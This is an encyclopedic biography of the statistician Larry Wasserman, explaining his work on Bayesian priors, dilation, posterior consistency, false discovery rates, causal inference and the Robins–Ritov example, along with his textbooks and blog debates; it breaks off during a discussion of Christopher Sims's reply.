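# Larry Wasserman: statistician at Carnegie Mellon and author of All of Statistics

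## Training and early Bayesian work, 1988 to 1999

Larry Wasserman (born 1959) is a Canadian-American statistician and a professor of statistics and data science and of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Many people in the field know him first for his textbook *All of Statistics*, and researchers know him for methods whose guarantees need few assumptions about the data. In 2026 the Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS), a joint committee of five societies, chose him for its Distinguished Achievement Award and Lectureship, a lifetime honour, citing his work in nonparametric, causal and Bayesian inference, machine learning, genetics and astronomy. He started out as a Bayesian and later became a public critic of Bayesian methods.

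Wasserman comes from Windsor, Ontario, and earned both his degrees at the University of Toronto. The National Academy of Sciences, which elected him in 2016, lists his doctorate as a 1988 degree in biostatistics. Robert Tibshirani supervised his thesis on belief functions, which express uncertainty without committing to exact probabilities. It won the Pierre Robillard Award of the Statistical Society of Canada (SSC), which is judged on the thesis alone and goes to at most one person a year, according to the SSC's *Xiaoting Li, 2026 Pierre Robillard Award Winner*. Wasserman went to Carnegie Mellon as a postdoctoral fellow in 1988, stayed, and was a professor there by 1996. His colleague Stephen Fienberg wrote in a profile for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics that Wasserman's early research at Carnegie Mellon earned him recognition as "a leading Bayesian innovator".

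### Posterior probability and coverage

Suppose a balance's random errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1 milligram. A technician wants to know θ, the difference between a sample's weight and its labeled weight. The balance shows a difference of x = 2.

A frequentist reports the interval x ± 1.96, here 0.04 to 3.96. Whatever θ is, 95% of readings fall within 1.96 of it, so 95% of intervals made this way contain θ. This rate is called the procedure's *coverage*. Frequentists judge a procedure by how often it errs over repeated samples, and they don't assign a probability to θ lying between 0.04 and 3.96.

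A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for θ before the reading. Past deliveries might suggest a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The *likelihood* is the probability density of the observed reading under the model, viewed as a function of θ; here it is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the *posterior*, which here is normal with mean 1 and variance 1/2. The interval from −0.39 to 2.39 holds 95% of the posterior. It is shorter than the frequentist interval and, unlike that interval, has a 95% probability of containing θ.

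The Bayesian interval contains θ about 99.4% of the time if θ is 0, but about 41% of the time if θ is 3. Averaged over the prior distribution of θ, the figure is exactly 95%, which is good enough for a Bayesian if the prior is right. A frequentist wants 95% coverage at every θ, including values like 3.

The disagreement disappears if every value of θ gets equal weight. The posterior interval is then x ± 1.96, with 95% posterior probability and 95% coverage. This flat prior is *improper*, meaning that its total over the whole line is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. Much of Wasserman's work in the 1990s concerned what a Bayesian should do when nobody can justify a particular prior.

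### Belief functions and dilation

One option is to avoid choosing a single prior. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, allow a person to put weight on a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. The belief in an event is the total weight on sets inside it, and its plausibility is the total weight on sets that overlap it. Shafer used the example of whether there is life around the star Sirius. Someone with no evidence can put all the weight on the set "life or no life", which gives life a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Every probability from 0 to 1 is compatible with these values, so a belief function can represent a set of probabilities. In robust Bayesian analysis, a statistician applies Bayes' rule to each member of such a set and reports the range of answers.

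In "Dilation for Sets of Probabilities" (1993), Wasserman and Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician at Carnegie Mellon, showed that new evidence can widen a range of probabilities whatever the evidence turns out to be, even though it ought to narrow the range.

If two events A and B each have probability 1/2 and nothing is known about how they depend on each other, the probability p that both happen can be anything from 0 (they never happen together) to 1/2 (they always do), with 1/4 for independence. If someone learns that B happened, the probability of A becomes p divided by 1/2, or 2p, which ranges from 0 to 1. If they learn that B did *not* happen, it becomes 1 − 2p, which also ranges from 0 to 1. Either way, the probability of A goes from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1, an effect called *dilation* that can be predicted before anyone learns whether B happened.

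Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, pointed out that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, that free information is worth having before a final decision. For example, suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if A happens. Before any news about B, the ticket is worth exactly 50 cents, so it is a good buy. Once B is known to have happened or not, the ticket could be worth anything from nothing to a dollar, and a person who judges bets by the worst case turns it down. Such a person should be willing to pay up to 10 cents to avoid hearing about B.

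The cause of the problem isn't obvious. Each value of p alone gives an ordinary probability for which free information does no harm. The problem arises from keeping all the values and then deciding by the worst case. A defender of sets of probabilities can also reply that B is strong evidence about A for most values of p, and that only the direction is unknown. Still, the example shows that a Bayesian who is unsure of the prior can't simply use a set of priors and rely on the data to resolve the uncertainty.

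### Default priors

The more popular option was to use a single prior chosen by a formal rule. By the 1990s most Bayesians held that a prior expresses personal belief, yet most Bayesian analyses used a standard "noninformative" prior. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) reviewed the rules and the problems they cause.

The oldest rule for choosing a prior, which goes back to Laplace, gives equal probability to every possibility. If the possibilities are "life" and "no life" around Sirius, life has probability 1/2. But splitting "no life" into "planets without life" and "no planets" lowers the probability of life to 1/3. Kass and Wasserman did not think this problem very serious in practice, since a scientist normally knows which level of detail makes sense. The rule has a similar problem with continuous quantities, because a prior that is flat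 in θ is not flat in e^θ.

Harold Jeffreys's 1946 rule addresses this problem by making the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can separate neighbouring values of the parameter. The rule gives equivalent answers on any scale. For the balance, it yields the flat prior. For a coin with probability p of heads, tossed a fixed number of times, it yields 1/√(p(1 − p)). If the coin is instead tossed until a set number of heads appears, the prior is 1/(p√(1 − p)), although both experiments can produce proportional likelihoods. Many Bayesians see this as a real drawback, because they hold that proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions.

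Kass and Wasserman traced how Jeffreys moved away from the idea of one logically correct prior and came to treat the choice of prior as a convention, like units of weight. They agreed, and compared a default prior to a default option in a computer package. On that view, a default prior should be judged by how well it works, and one way to judge it is by the coverage of its posterior intervals. In regular problems with one parameter and n observations, the coverage of a one-sided posterior interval generally differs from its target by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. With Jeffreys's prior, the difference shrinks like 1/n.

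A flat prior can also go badly wrong, as in an example from Mervyn Stone that Kass and Wasserman retold. Someone rolls a four-sided die with faces a, a⁻¹, b and b⁻¹ many times and records the results, crossing out a and a⁻¹ whenever they are adjacent, and likewise b and b⁻¹. The remaining string is θ. One more roll, with the same crossing-out, turns θ into x, and the task is to infer θ from x. Four strings could have led to x, all with equal likelihood, so a flat prior gives each a posterior probability of 1/4. In three of the four, the last roll caused a cancellation, so the posterior probability of a cancellation is 3/4 for every x. But only one of the die's four faces cancels the last symbol of θ, so the true frequency of cancellation is 1/4 for every θ.

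Unlike that example, the problem of many means is not artificial. Suppose the technician weighs 100 different samples once each, every one is off by 1 milligram, and the technician wants to estimate the sum of the squared differences. The true answer is 100. Measurement error inflates the squares, so the squared readings add up to about 200, and a sensible estimate subtracts the excess 100. The flat prior gives a posterior that instead adds another 100, because it spreads each θ around its reading with variance 1. The posterior centres near 300 with a standard deviation of about 32, so a 95% lower limit is around 250, far above the truth. Charles Stein proved in 1959 that the coverage of this kind of interval goes to zero as the number of means grows, provided the true sum does not grow too fast. Although each of the 100 separate intervals still has 95% coverage, the flat prior overwhelms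 the data when estimating the total.

A common remedy is to replace the improper prior with a proper one that is extremely spread out. Kass and Wasserman criticized this approach because a prior spread out enough to approximate the flat prior will also give a posterior that approximates the bad one. Using a set of priors did not help either, since the usual way of widening a flat prior into a set gives bounds of minus and plus infinity for the posterior mean. Wasserman had proved in 1995 that, under certain regularity conditions, any set with finite bounds must be unrealistically small. Such a set built around a normal curve, for example, leaves out every shifted copy of that curve.

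They concluded that when data are plentiful relative to the number of unknowns, the likelihood dominates, reasonable defaults agree, and Jeffreys's rule with its variants is "the default among the defaults". When data are scarce, they called it dangerous to trust any default. They admitted that they had no straightforward way to tell which situation an analyst is in, and named this the biggest open issue. It is a large gap, since the analyst who most needs a default usually has few data.

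### When the posterior settles on the truth

Nonparametric inference does not assume that the data follow a formula with a fixed, small number of unknown parameters, so "plentiful relative to the number of unknowns" has no clear meaning there. The unknown can be an entire density curve, and the prior is then a probability distribution over curves. Hardly anyone has firm beliefs about an entire curve. A minimal requirement is *consistency*, which means that the posterior should concentrate around the true curve as data accumulate. This requirement is frequentist in spirit because it concerns how the posterior behaves when the truth is fixed.

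Joseph Doob had proved in 1949 that the posterior is consistent for every truth outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero. But Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, noted that a prior with all its probability on one curve g satisfies Doob's theorem and is inconsistent for every truth except g. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman had found subtler failures in 1986. Their prior gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, under a weak notion of closeness in which curves of quite different shapes can be close, and the posterior was still inconsistent.

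Barron and colleagues used a stricter measure, the Hellinger distance, which for two densities f and g is the square root of ∫(√f − √g)². It is small only when f and g give nearly the same probability to every event. They proved that, under two conditions, the posterior probability of every Hellinger neighbourhood of the true density f₀ tends to 1 with probability one.

- The prior gives positive probability, for every ε > 0, to the set of densities f with ∫ f₀ log(f₀/f) < ε. This integral is the average rate per observation at which the data favour f₀ over f, so the prior must include curves that the data can barely tell from the truth.
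- The prior gives little probability to very rough curves. Apart from a portion that is exponentially small in the sample size n, a limited number of upper envelopes must be enough to cover all the curves, and that number may grow only at a slow exponential rate.

The proof expresses the posterior probability of being far from the truth as a fraction. The roughness condition makes the numerator shrink exponentially, while the closeness condition keeps the denominator from shrinking that fast.

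Their counterexample shows why roughness matters. The true density is flat between 0 and 1. The prior puts half its probability on smooth curves, some of them arbitrarily close to flat, and half on jagged curves. The jagged curves are made by cutting the interval into 2N² equal slices, for every N, and setting the density to 2 on half of the slices and 0 on the rest. After n observations, some jagged curves equal 2 at every data point, so each has a likelihood 2ⁿ times that of the true density. Only about one in 2ⁿ of the curves at the finer levels does this, which nearly cancels the gain in likelihood, and the average likelihood of the jagged half falls only about as fast as 1/n. The smooth half has very little prior probability close to the flat curve, and its average likelihood drops below a multiple of e^(−2√n) infinitely often. So however much data is collected, the posterior keeps returning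 to near certainty that the true density is jagged.

The paper also gave examples of priors that meet the theorem's conditions, including certain random histograms and some Pólya trees. A Pólya tree repeatedly halves the interval and randomly divides the probability between the halves. It meets the conditions if the splits become close to even fast enough and the true density is not infinitely far from the prior's average density. Consistency is a weak property, though. The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not guarantee that a 95% posterior region will have 95% coverage at any realistic sample size.

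### The Presidents' Award

In 1999 Wasserman won the COPSS Presidents' Award, which goes each year to a young statistician for outstanding contributions to the profession. Tibshirani had won it three years earlier. Wasserman's university web page, *Larry Wasserman*, and Fienberg both describe it as a prize for the outstanding statistician under 40. COPSS's *Presidents' Award* gives a slightly looser rule for the years before 2005, when the winner had to be under 41 throughout the calendar year of the award. Wasserman turned 40 in 1999, so that was his last year of eligibility.

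## Nonparametric methods, causal inference and the textbooks, 1999 to 2010

After 1999 Wasserman worked less on priors and more on methods that do not need them. Fienberg wrote that he increasingly challenged conventional Bayesian thinking and argued for calibrating statistical tools by how often they err. He also spent more time with computer scientists. In *Larry Wasserman Elected to National Academy of Sciences* (Rea, 2016), Tom Mitchell, a former head of Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department, recalled Wasserman as one of the first faculty members in the research centre that became the department. In 2002 the Statistical Society of Canada (SSC) and the Centre de recherches mathématiques (CRM) in Montreal gave him their joint CRM-SSC Prize in Statistics.

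### The price of few assumptions

The example data sets that Wasserman posted for his textbook *All of Statistics* include the waits between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which cluster around 55 minutes and around 80. An analyst who assumes a normal curve estimates only a mean and a standard deviation, and the fitted curve peaks near 70 minutes, close to the dip between the clusters. More data makes those two estimates more precise, but the curve still has only one peak. A nonparametric estimate assumes little more than that the density is smooth, and with enough data it shows both peaks.

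A simple estimate of this kind counts the observations within a distance h of a point, then divides by the sample size and by the size of the window. A wide window blurs peaks into dips, which causes a systematic error (bias) of order h². A narrow window catches few observations, so the estimate varies more from sample to sample. With n observations in d dimensions, its variance is of order 1/(nhᵈ). The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or roughly h⁴ + 1/(nhᵈ). The best choice of h shrinks like n^(−1/(4+d)), and the error then shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)). No method achieves a faster rate across all densities with bounded second derivatives.

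With a correct parametric model, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving it takes twice the data. Halving the nonparametric error takes only modestly more in one dimension, about 2.4 times the data. In ten dimensions it takes about 11 times the data, and cutting the error to a tenth takes more than 3,000 times, because high-dimensional space is mostly empty. A window that spans half the range of the data in each of ten directions covers less than a thousandth of the space.

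### False discoveries

Large data sets also require many tests. A test's *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect (the "null hypothesis"). An astronomer who tests a million pixels for light and flags those with a p-value below 5% will flag about 50,000 even if the image contains no light sources. The traditional Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false detection below 5%, but it misses many faint sources.

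Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a compromise in 1995. They controlled the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries, counting the share as zero if there are none. Their procedure sorts the m p-values, compares the i-th smallest with αi/m, finds the last one below its limit, and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Miller, Genovese and colleagues, in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Astrophysical Data Analysis*, an introduction for astronomers that Wasserman co-wrote, worked through an example with ten p-values and α at 5%:

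| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0405 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.050 |

The fifth p-value, 0.023, is the last one below its limit, so there are five discoveries. The third is one of them, even though 0.018 is above its limit of 0.015. Uncorrected testing at 5% would give nine discoveries and Bonferroni would give one.

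Genovese and Wasserman (2002), in *Operating characteristics and extensions of the false discovery rate procedure*, showed that with very many tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure behaves like a fixed cutoff between Bonferroni's α/m and the uncorrected α. They also defined a matching rate for missed effects, the expected share of unrejected null hypotheses that are false, and found the cutoff that minimizes it while holding the false discovery rate to α. The Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is stricter than this one. The procedure's actual false discovery rate is α times the share of null hypotheses that are true, so if a quarter of them are false, a nominal 5% rate is actually 3.75%.

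A researcher can use up this slack by estimating how many null hypotheses are true. Benjamini and Hochberg, and later John Storey, had proposed ways to do so. Storey's method performed well in his simulations, but no one had proved that the error rate stays below α. Genovese and Wasserman proved this for large numbers of tests, under weak conditions, in *A Stochastic Process Approach to False Discovery Control* (2004).

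The 2004 paper also addressed a limitation of the false discovery rate, which is an average over imagined repetitions of a study, while a scientist has only one study. If no effect is real and the tests are independent, for example, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% finds nothing in 95% of studies, and in the other 5% everything it finds is false. The share of false discoveries in any one of these studies is therefore either 0 or 100%.

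Genovese and Wasserman therefore looked for an upper bound on the share of false discoveries in the study at hand. They treated that share as a random curve, with one value for each possible cutoff, and built a bound that lies above the whole curve with 95% probability. Since the bound holds at every cutoff at once, a researcher can choose the cutoff after seeing the data.

One version of the bound is exact for any number of tests. It starts from every possible way of labelling the null hypotheses true or false. The p-values of true null hypotheses should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a labelling is kept only if the p-values of the hypotheses it labels true pass a test of evenness. The bound at each cutoff is the largest share of rejections that are false under any remaining labelling.

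Genovese and Wasserman tried this on 15 p-values from the 1995 article, where the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure makes four discoveries at the 5% level. The bound on the false share among those four was 25%, well above the 5% average. Oddly, the bound was also 25% at a much looser cutoff, just below 0.43, and it was lowest, at 11%, when the cutoff was about 0.32. They explained that their bound runs high at small cutoffs, and that a different test of evenness could change the result considerably. The guarantee holds for any valid test, but the choice of test affects how informative the bound is.

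### Searching the sky

Miller and colleagues compared the methods on simulated images of a million pixels, 40,000 of which belonged to light sources. These are the averages over 100 runs:

| Rule | Source pixels found | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected "2σ" cutoff | 31,497 | 22,728 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 30,389 | 1,505 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 27,137 | 0 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gave up about 1,100 real detections to avoid more than 21,000 false ones.

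Miller and colleagues then turned to the Hubble Deep Field, a very long exposure of a small patch of sky. Alexander Szalay and two colleagues had combined its colour bands into one image and picked out source pixels with a cutoff equivalent to a p-value of 0.0076. Miller's group ran the procedure in reverse to find the error rate implied by this cutoff. About 70,000 pixels passed the cutoff, and on average up to 11% of them could be false detections. Miller's group judged that the earlier analysis had not let in many.

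The 11% bound assumes independent pixels, but the telescope smears light over blocks of about ten. A version of the procedure that allows for any dependence divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For an image of this size the sum is about 14, which would push the bound past 100%. That correction is probably far stricter than simple blurring requires, and Miller and colleagues left a proper treatment to later work.

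The method also helped in the search for ripples that sound waves in the early universe should have left in the way galaxies cluster today. Miller, Nichol and Batuski, working without Wasserman, applied it to three surveys of galaxies and clusters. Five points departed from a smooth curve with the false discovery rate set at 10%, and eight did at 25%. The departures formed two dips, which the researchers identified as the expected ripples.

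### Causes without experiments

Causal inference means estimating what would happen if someone changed something, as opposed to what tends to occur together. Statisticians usually hold that this requires either a randomised experiment or measurements of every common cause. Yet Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and separately Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma, had developed algorithms that infer causes from observational data even when some common causes are unmeasured, and had proved that the answers converge to the truth. In *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman (2003) set out to explain how both sides could be right.

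The algorithms represent causes as arrows in a graph with no loops. They rely on the *Markov assumption* that, once a variable's direct causes are known, the variables it does not affect carry no more information about it. They also rely on *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent only because an arrow is missing, never because effects happen to cancel out.

In the paper's main example, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all their common causes, which nobody has measured. The variables are standardised and follow X = aZ + noise and Y = bX + cZ + noise, so the correlation between X and Y is b + ac. A correlation of zero could mean that smoking has no effect (b = 0) and Z does not affect both variables. It could also mean that, for example, b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, in which case smoking has a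 large effect that the common causes exactly cancel. Faithfulness excludes the second case, so the algorithm concludes that smoking does not cause the disease. If X and Y are correlated, it returns "no conclusion".

With more variables, the algorithms can also detect a cause. Suppose X comes before Y and Y before Z, and every pair is associated. If the association between X and Z disappears when Y is held fixed, but the other two associations remain when the third variable is held fixed, then under faithfulness Y must be a cause of Z.

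Defenders of faithfulness argue that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, because it has probability zero if a, b and c come from any smooth distribution. Robins and colleagues added that researchers already rely on the assumption whenever they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is small. As a reason for doubt, they mentioned that four variables can have 18,300 different patterns of conditional independence, and graphs of this kind can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them.

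Effects that *almost* cancel are a bigger problem, because faithfulness allows them. If c is −0.79 in the smoking example, the correlation is 0.009. In a sample of 10,000 people, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.01, so the data look as they would if smoking did nothing. A sample of a million would be large enough to detect this correlation, but not the smaller one that results if c is −0.7999. For every sample size, a large causal effect can produce data that are indistinguishable from data produced with no causal effect.

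The convergence proofs are correct, but they are *pointwise*. For any fixed values of a, b and c, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows, at a speed that depends on those unknown values. With a *uniform* guarantee, a single sample size would make the probability of a serious error small whatever the values are. Robins and colleagues proved that no test has this guarantee when common causes may be unmeasured, whatever else the researcher measures. There are also no uniformly consistent estimates of the size of the effect, and no valid confidence intervals that shrink to the true value.

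Randomising X removes the problem because Z then no longer affects X. Measuring Z also works if Z takes only a few values, but generally not if Z is continuous and nothing is known about how smoothly the other variables depend on it. When the time order of the variables is unknown, the problem appears even without unmeasured causes.

A Bayesian analysis has the same problem, because its result depends on the prior probability of confounding. If the prior gives each graph a fixed probability and the effects a smooth distribution, the near-cancellations that matter at sample size n become less probable as n grows. When X and Y are independent, the posterior then concentrates on "no effect". But if the prior probability that there is no unmeasured common cause is very small relative to the sample size, the posterior odds never become decisive.

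Defenders of the algorithms replied by strengthening the assumption. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, proposed versions of faithfulness that exclude near-cancellations as well as exact ones. They showed that, for linear models, these assumptions make the usual algorithms, some with modifications, uniformly consistent even when the time order is unknown. In the smoking example, an analyst might assume that any nonzero correlation is at least 0.05, and a sample of a few thousand people would then be enough. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, achieved uniform consistency with a weaker condition, which limits near-cancellation only among three variables that are all directly linked.

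These replies are mathematically sound, but the scientist still has to supply the 0.05. The data can't show that smaller correlations never occur, so the guarantee depends on the background knowledge behind that number. Robins and colleagues had ended with three options for observational studies, all of which they called controversial: measure as many common causes as possible, report how the answer changes with the amount of hidden confounding, or keep using the search algorithms and accept weaker guarantees.

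### The textbooks

*All of Statistics* (2004) has a chapter each on causal inference and directed graphs, which was unusual for an introductory text. Wasserman admitted that the title is an exaggeration if taken literally. He wrote the book for people who want to learn probability and statistics quickly, especially graduate students and advanced undergraduates in computer science, mathematics and statistics. It assumes calculus and a little linear algebra, but no prior knowledge of statistics.

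*All of Statistics* begins with five chapters on probability. The part on inference starts with nonparametric estimates and the bootstrap, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate by resampling the data, followed by parametric models, testing, Bayesian inference and decision theory. The last part covers regression, causal inference, graphical models, curve estimation, classification and simulation. Older introductions usually left the bootstrap, curve estimation and classification to later courses.

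Springer's page for *All of Statistics* quotes only favourable reviews. Eric Ziegel wrote in *Technometrics* that he would choose the book if he had to learn mathematical statistics again, and Matthew Langdon, in the *Journal of Applied Statistics*, thought its greatest strength was as a first point of reference. Machine Learning Mastery, a commercial tutorial site, also liked its clarity but found it so compact that it often reads like an encyclopedia, which is hard on newcomers looking for intuition. That criticism is fair, since the book fits 24 chapters into 442 pages.

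The International Society for Bayesian Analysis (ISBA) awarded *All of Statistics* its DeGroot Prize, which is named after Morris DeGroot, the founding head of Wasserman's department. ISBA's *DeGroot Prize* page lists the award under 2005, though some accounts date it to 2006. The previous winner was Christian Robert's *The Bayesian Choice*. The prize is open to books on any approach to inference, and Wasserman's has one chapter on Bayesian methods.

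Wasserman's *All of Nonparametric Statistics* (2006) is for master's students and researchers. One theme is how hard it is to put valid error bars on an estimated curve. The best window width leaves a bias about as large as the random error, so a standard 95% band around the estimate covers a smoothed version of the true curve rather than the curve itself. Wasserman advised accepting this and saying so when reporting the result. Greg Ridgeway, in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, called the book well written, "albeit brief".

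Twenty years later, Wasserman published *All of Regression* (2026) with the statistician Isabella Verdinelli. The book is only 238 pages long and covers topics from linear regression to causal inference and conformal prediction, with short introductions to neural networks and deep learning.

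## The blog, public arguments and views on AI, 2011 to 2013

In 2012 Wasserman started a blog called *Normal Deviate*, after the statistician's term for a random draw from the normal curve. He wrote about statistics and machine learning, and often about the dispute between Bayesians and frequentists. The blog ran for about a year and a half. When he announced in December 2013 that he was stopping, at least for a while, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo called him "one of the wisest blog-voices" on the foundations of statistics (*Deconstructing Larry Wasserman*, Mayo 2013). She had been arguing with him on her own blog since 2012.

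### Low assumptions, high dimensions

Their argument was about "Low Assumptions, High Dimensions", Wasserman's 2011 paper for a special issue of the journal *Rationality, Markets and Morals*. It opens with a joke by the comedian Al Franken, who compared asking whether the media lean left or right to asking whether the trouble with Al-Qaeda is too much oil in their hummus. Wasserman thought the usual debates about the foundations of statistics missed the point in the same way. He thought the pressing problem was that scientists need methods that work with very many variables and methods that assume very little, but many of the new high-dimensional methods rest on strong assumptions.

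He discussed several ways to assume less. An analyst can look for an adequate model, whose typical data sets resemble the real one, instead of the true model. More radically, some machine learning researchers predict a sequence of numbers without assuming that a random process produced it, and Wasserman asked why philosophers of statistics ignored this work. A Bayesian can put a prior on the set of all distributions, but Wasserman objected that this guarantees only that the answer agrees with the prior, and he called that guarantee "solipsistic". His own 1999 consistency theorem is a partial exception, since it covers some priors of this kind.

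The econometrician Aris Spanos (2012) replied in *U-PHIL* on Mayo's blog. Playing devil's advocate, he questioned whether weak assumptions are preferable, given that they reduce precision. He also disliked the slogan that all models are wrong. He considered it an unhelpful truism if it means only that models idealise, and he argued that if it means the data could not have come from the model, nobody should trust inferences from that model. Wasserman (2012), in his own *U-PHIL* reply, readily conceded the loss of precision: "Accuracy is an illusion if it comes from assumptions, not from data." He wanted methods that hold at any sample size and for any distribution, and gave the standard interval for a median as an example.

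Each of ten independent measurements falls below the median with probability 1/2, so the number below it has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses. The interval from the second smallest measurement to the second largest misses the median only if at most one or at least nine measurements fall below it, which has probability 22/1024. The interval's coverage is therefore 97.9% for every continuous distribution.

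Spanos has a point, because if the data are normal, an interval of this kind is about 25% wider in large samples than the usual one around the mean. But if the data are skewed, the mean and the median differ, and with more data the usual interval closes in on the mean instead of the median. An analyst who can check the normal assumption should probably use the narrower interval. Ten measurements are far too few for that check, and thousands of variables require much more checking.

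Mayo raised a different objection, doubting that the new methods had left the old debate behind. Machine learning researchers judge a prediction rule by its error rate on data they held back while fitting it, which is a frequentist standard. Wasserman himself had written that a Bayesian method checked this way is "Bayesian in form not substance". Mayo also distinguished prediction from scientific inference. In prediction a low error rate is enough, and the researcher eventually learns whether the rule worked. A scientist usually gets no such confirmation and wants to know how severely the data have tested a particular claim.

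Wasserman came to agree with part of this. In *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), he wrote that a year and a half of blogging had convinced him that the Bayesian–frequentist debate still mattered, because many people, including statisticians, were confused about the distinction. He argued that with high-dimensional models, people have to choose between guaranteed error rates and an analysis of their beliefs. He didn't mind which they chose as long as they were clear about what they gave up. He was all for "objective Bayes" if it meant Bayesian procedures with good error rates, but he called that frequentist inference in Bayesian clothing.

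He also listed results that he thought Bayesians had never adequately answered. One was David Freedman's 1965 theorem about data that can take infinitely many values. For most combinations of a true distribution and a prior, in a topological sense of "most", the posterior never converges and keeps returning to near certainty about wrong answers.

### The Robins and Ritov example

Wasserman's best-known argument for having to choose uses an example that James Robins, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Ya'acov Ritov published in 1997. Wasserman put a simplified version in *All of Statistics* and returned to the example on his blog in August 2012, in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*.

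Suppose a hospital has detailed records on 10,000 patients and wants to know what share of such patients have a disease that only an expensive test can detect. A computer decides at random whom to test, with a probability that depends on the patient's record. The hospital chose the rule, so it knows every patient's probability. Here is a simple case with two kinds of patient:

| Patients | Number | Ill | Probability of a test | Positive tests | Positive tests ÷ probability |
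|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.9 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Robust | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 |

The true share is 50%. Of the 7,000 patients tested, 4,100 are positive, or 59%, which is too high because the rule makes frail patients more likely to be tested. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each positive result by that patient's probability of being tested. A positive result from a robust patient counts twice, because it also represents a robust patient who wasn't tested. The weighted total is 5,000 out of 10,000, which matches the true share.

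With only two kinds of patient, anyone could estimate the two illness rates separately and average them. Robins and Wasserman therefore imagined something like 100,000 measurements on each patient. No two records are alike, and the illness rate could depend on the record in any way at all. The weighted estimate still works, because it needs only the probabilities. Robins and Wasserman used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded, independent quantities can stray from its expected value. If every patient has at least a probability δ of a test, the true share lies within

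√( log(2/α) / (2nδ²) )

of the estimate with probability at least 1 − α. For 10,000 patients, δ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, this is about 0.027, so the hospital gets a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. The number of measurements per patient does not appear in the formula. The value of δ matters a great deal, though. If some patients have only a 1% probability of a test, the same formula gives plus or minus 1.36, which is useless for a share between 0 and 1.

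The simple estimator can also exceed 1, and it ignores everything in the record except the probability. Robins and Wasserman pointed to improved versions that fix both problems and still use the probabilities.

### Why the likelihood drops the probabilities

A Bayesian learns from data only through the likelihood. Suppose a patient has probability π of being tested, and θ is the illness rate among people with that patient's record. A positive test contributes πθ to the likelihood, a negative test contributes π(1 − θ), and a patient without a test contributes 1 − π. Since the hospital knows every π, the factors π and 1 − π are constants, and they cancel when the Bayesian rescales the posterior to total 1. Only the factors θ and 1 − θ for tested patients remain. The posterior is therefore the same whatever rule the hospital used to set the testing probabilities, unless the prior links θ to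 π.

What remains carries very little information about the overall share. Suppose there are a million possible records, all equally common, and the prior treats their illness rates as independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Before any data come in, the average of these rates is almost certain to be very close to 50%. Each test changes the estimate for only one record, so even if the hospital tested 10,000 patients with different records and every test came back positive, the posterior estimate of the overall share would rise only to about 50.2%.

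A more sensible prior treats the rates as draws from a common distribution with an unknown average, so each test also gives information about the untested patients. Robins and Wasserman noted that a prior of this type does as well as the weighted estimate when every patient has the same probability of being tested. When the probabilities vary, its estimate is wrong. In the hospital example, the estimate would settle at 59%, the share among tested patients, if the Bayesian did not know which patients were frail.

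Robins and Ritov had proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent. No sample size is large enough to make such an estimator reliably close to the truth in every possible case, and the same is true of searching for causes without experiments. This is awkward for anyone who accepts the *likelihood principle*, the rule that proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of Robins's work, explains that a procedure obeying the principle must give the same answer whatever π is, and therefore can't have good frequentist properties in this problem.

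### Sims's reply

The Nobel Prize winner in the title was Christopher Sims, an economist at Princeton. He had answered the textbook version in a paper, "On an Example of Larry Wasserman". He suggested that a Bayesian could keep just one number for each patient, 1/π after a positive test and 0 otherwise. A Bayesian model for those numbers gives a posterior close to the weighted estimate. Sims also pointed out that the textbook version assumed no smoothness, so one could not use the illness rate for one record to learn about the rate for a nearly identical one.

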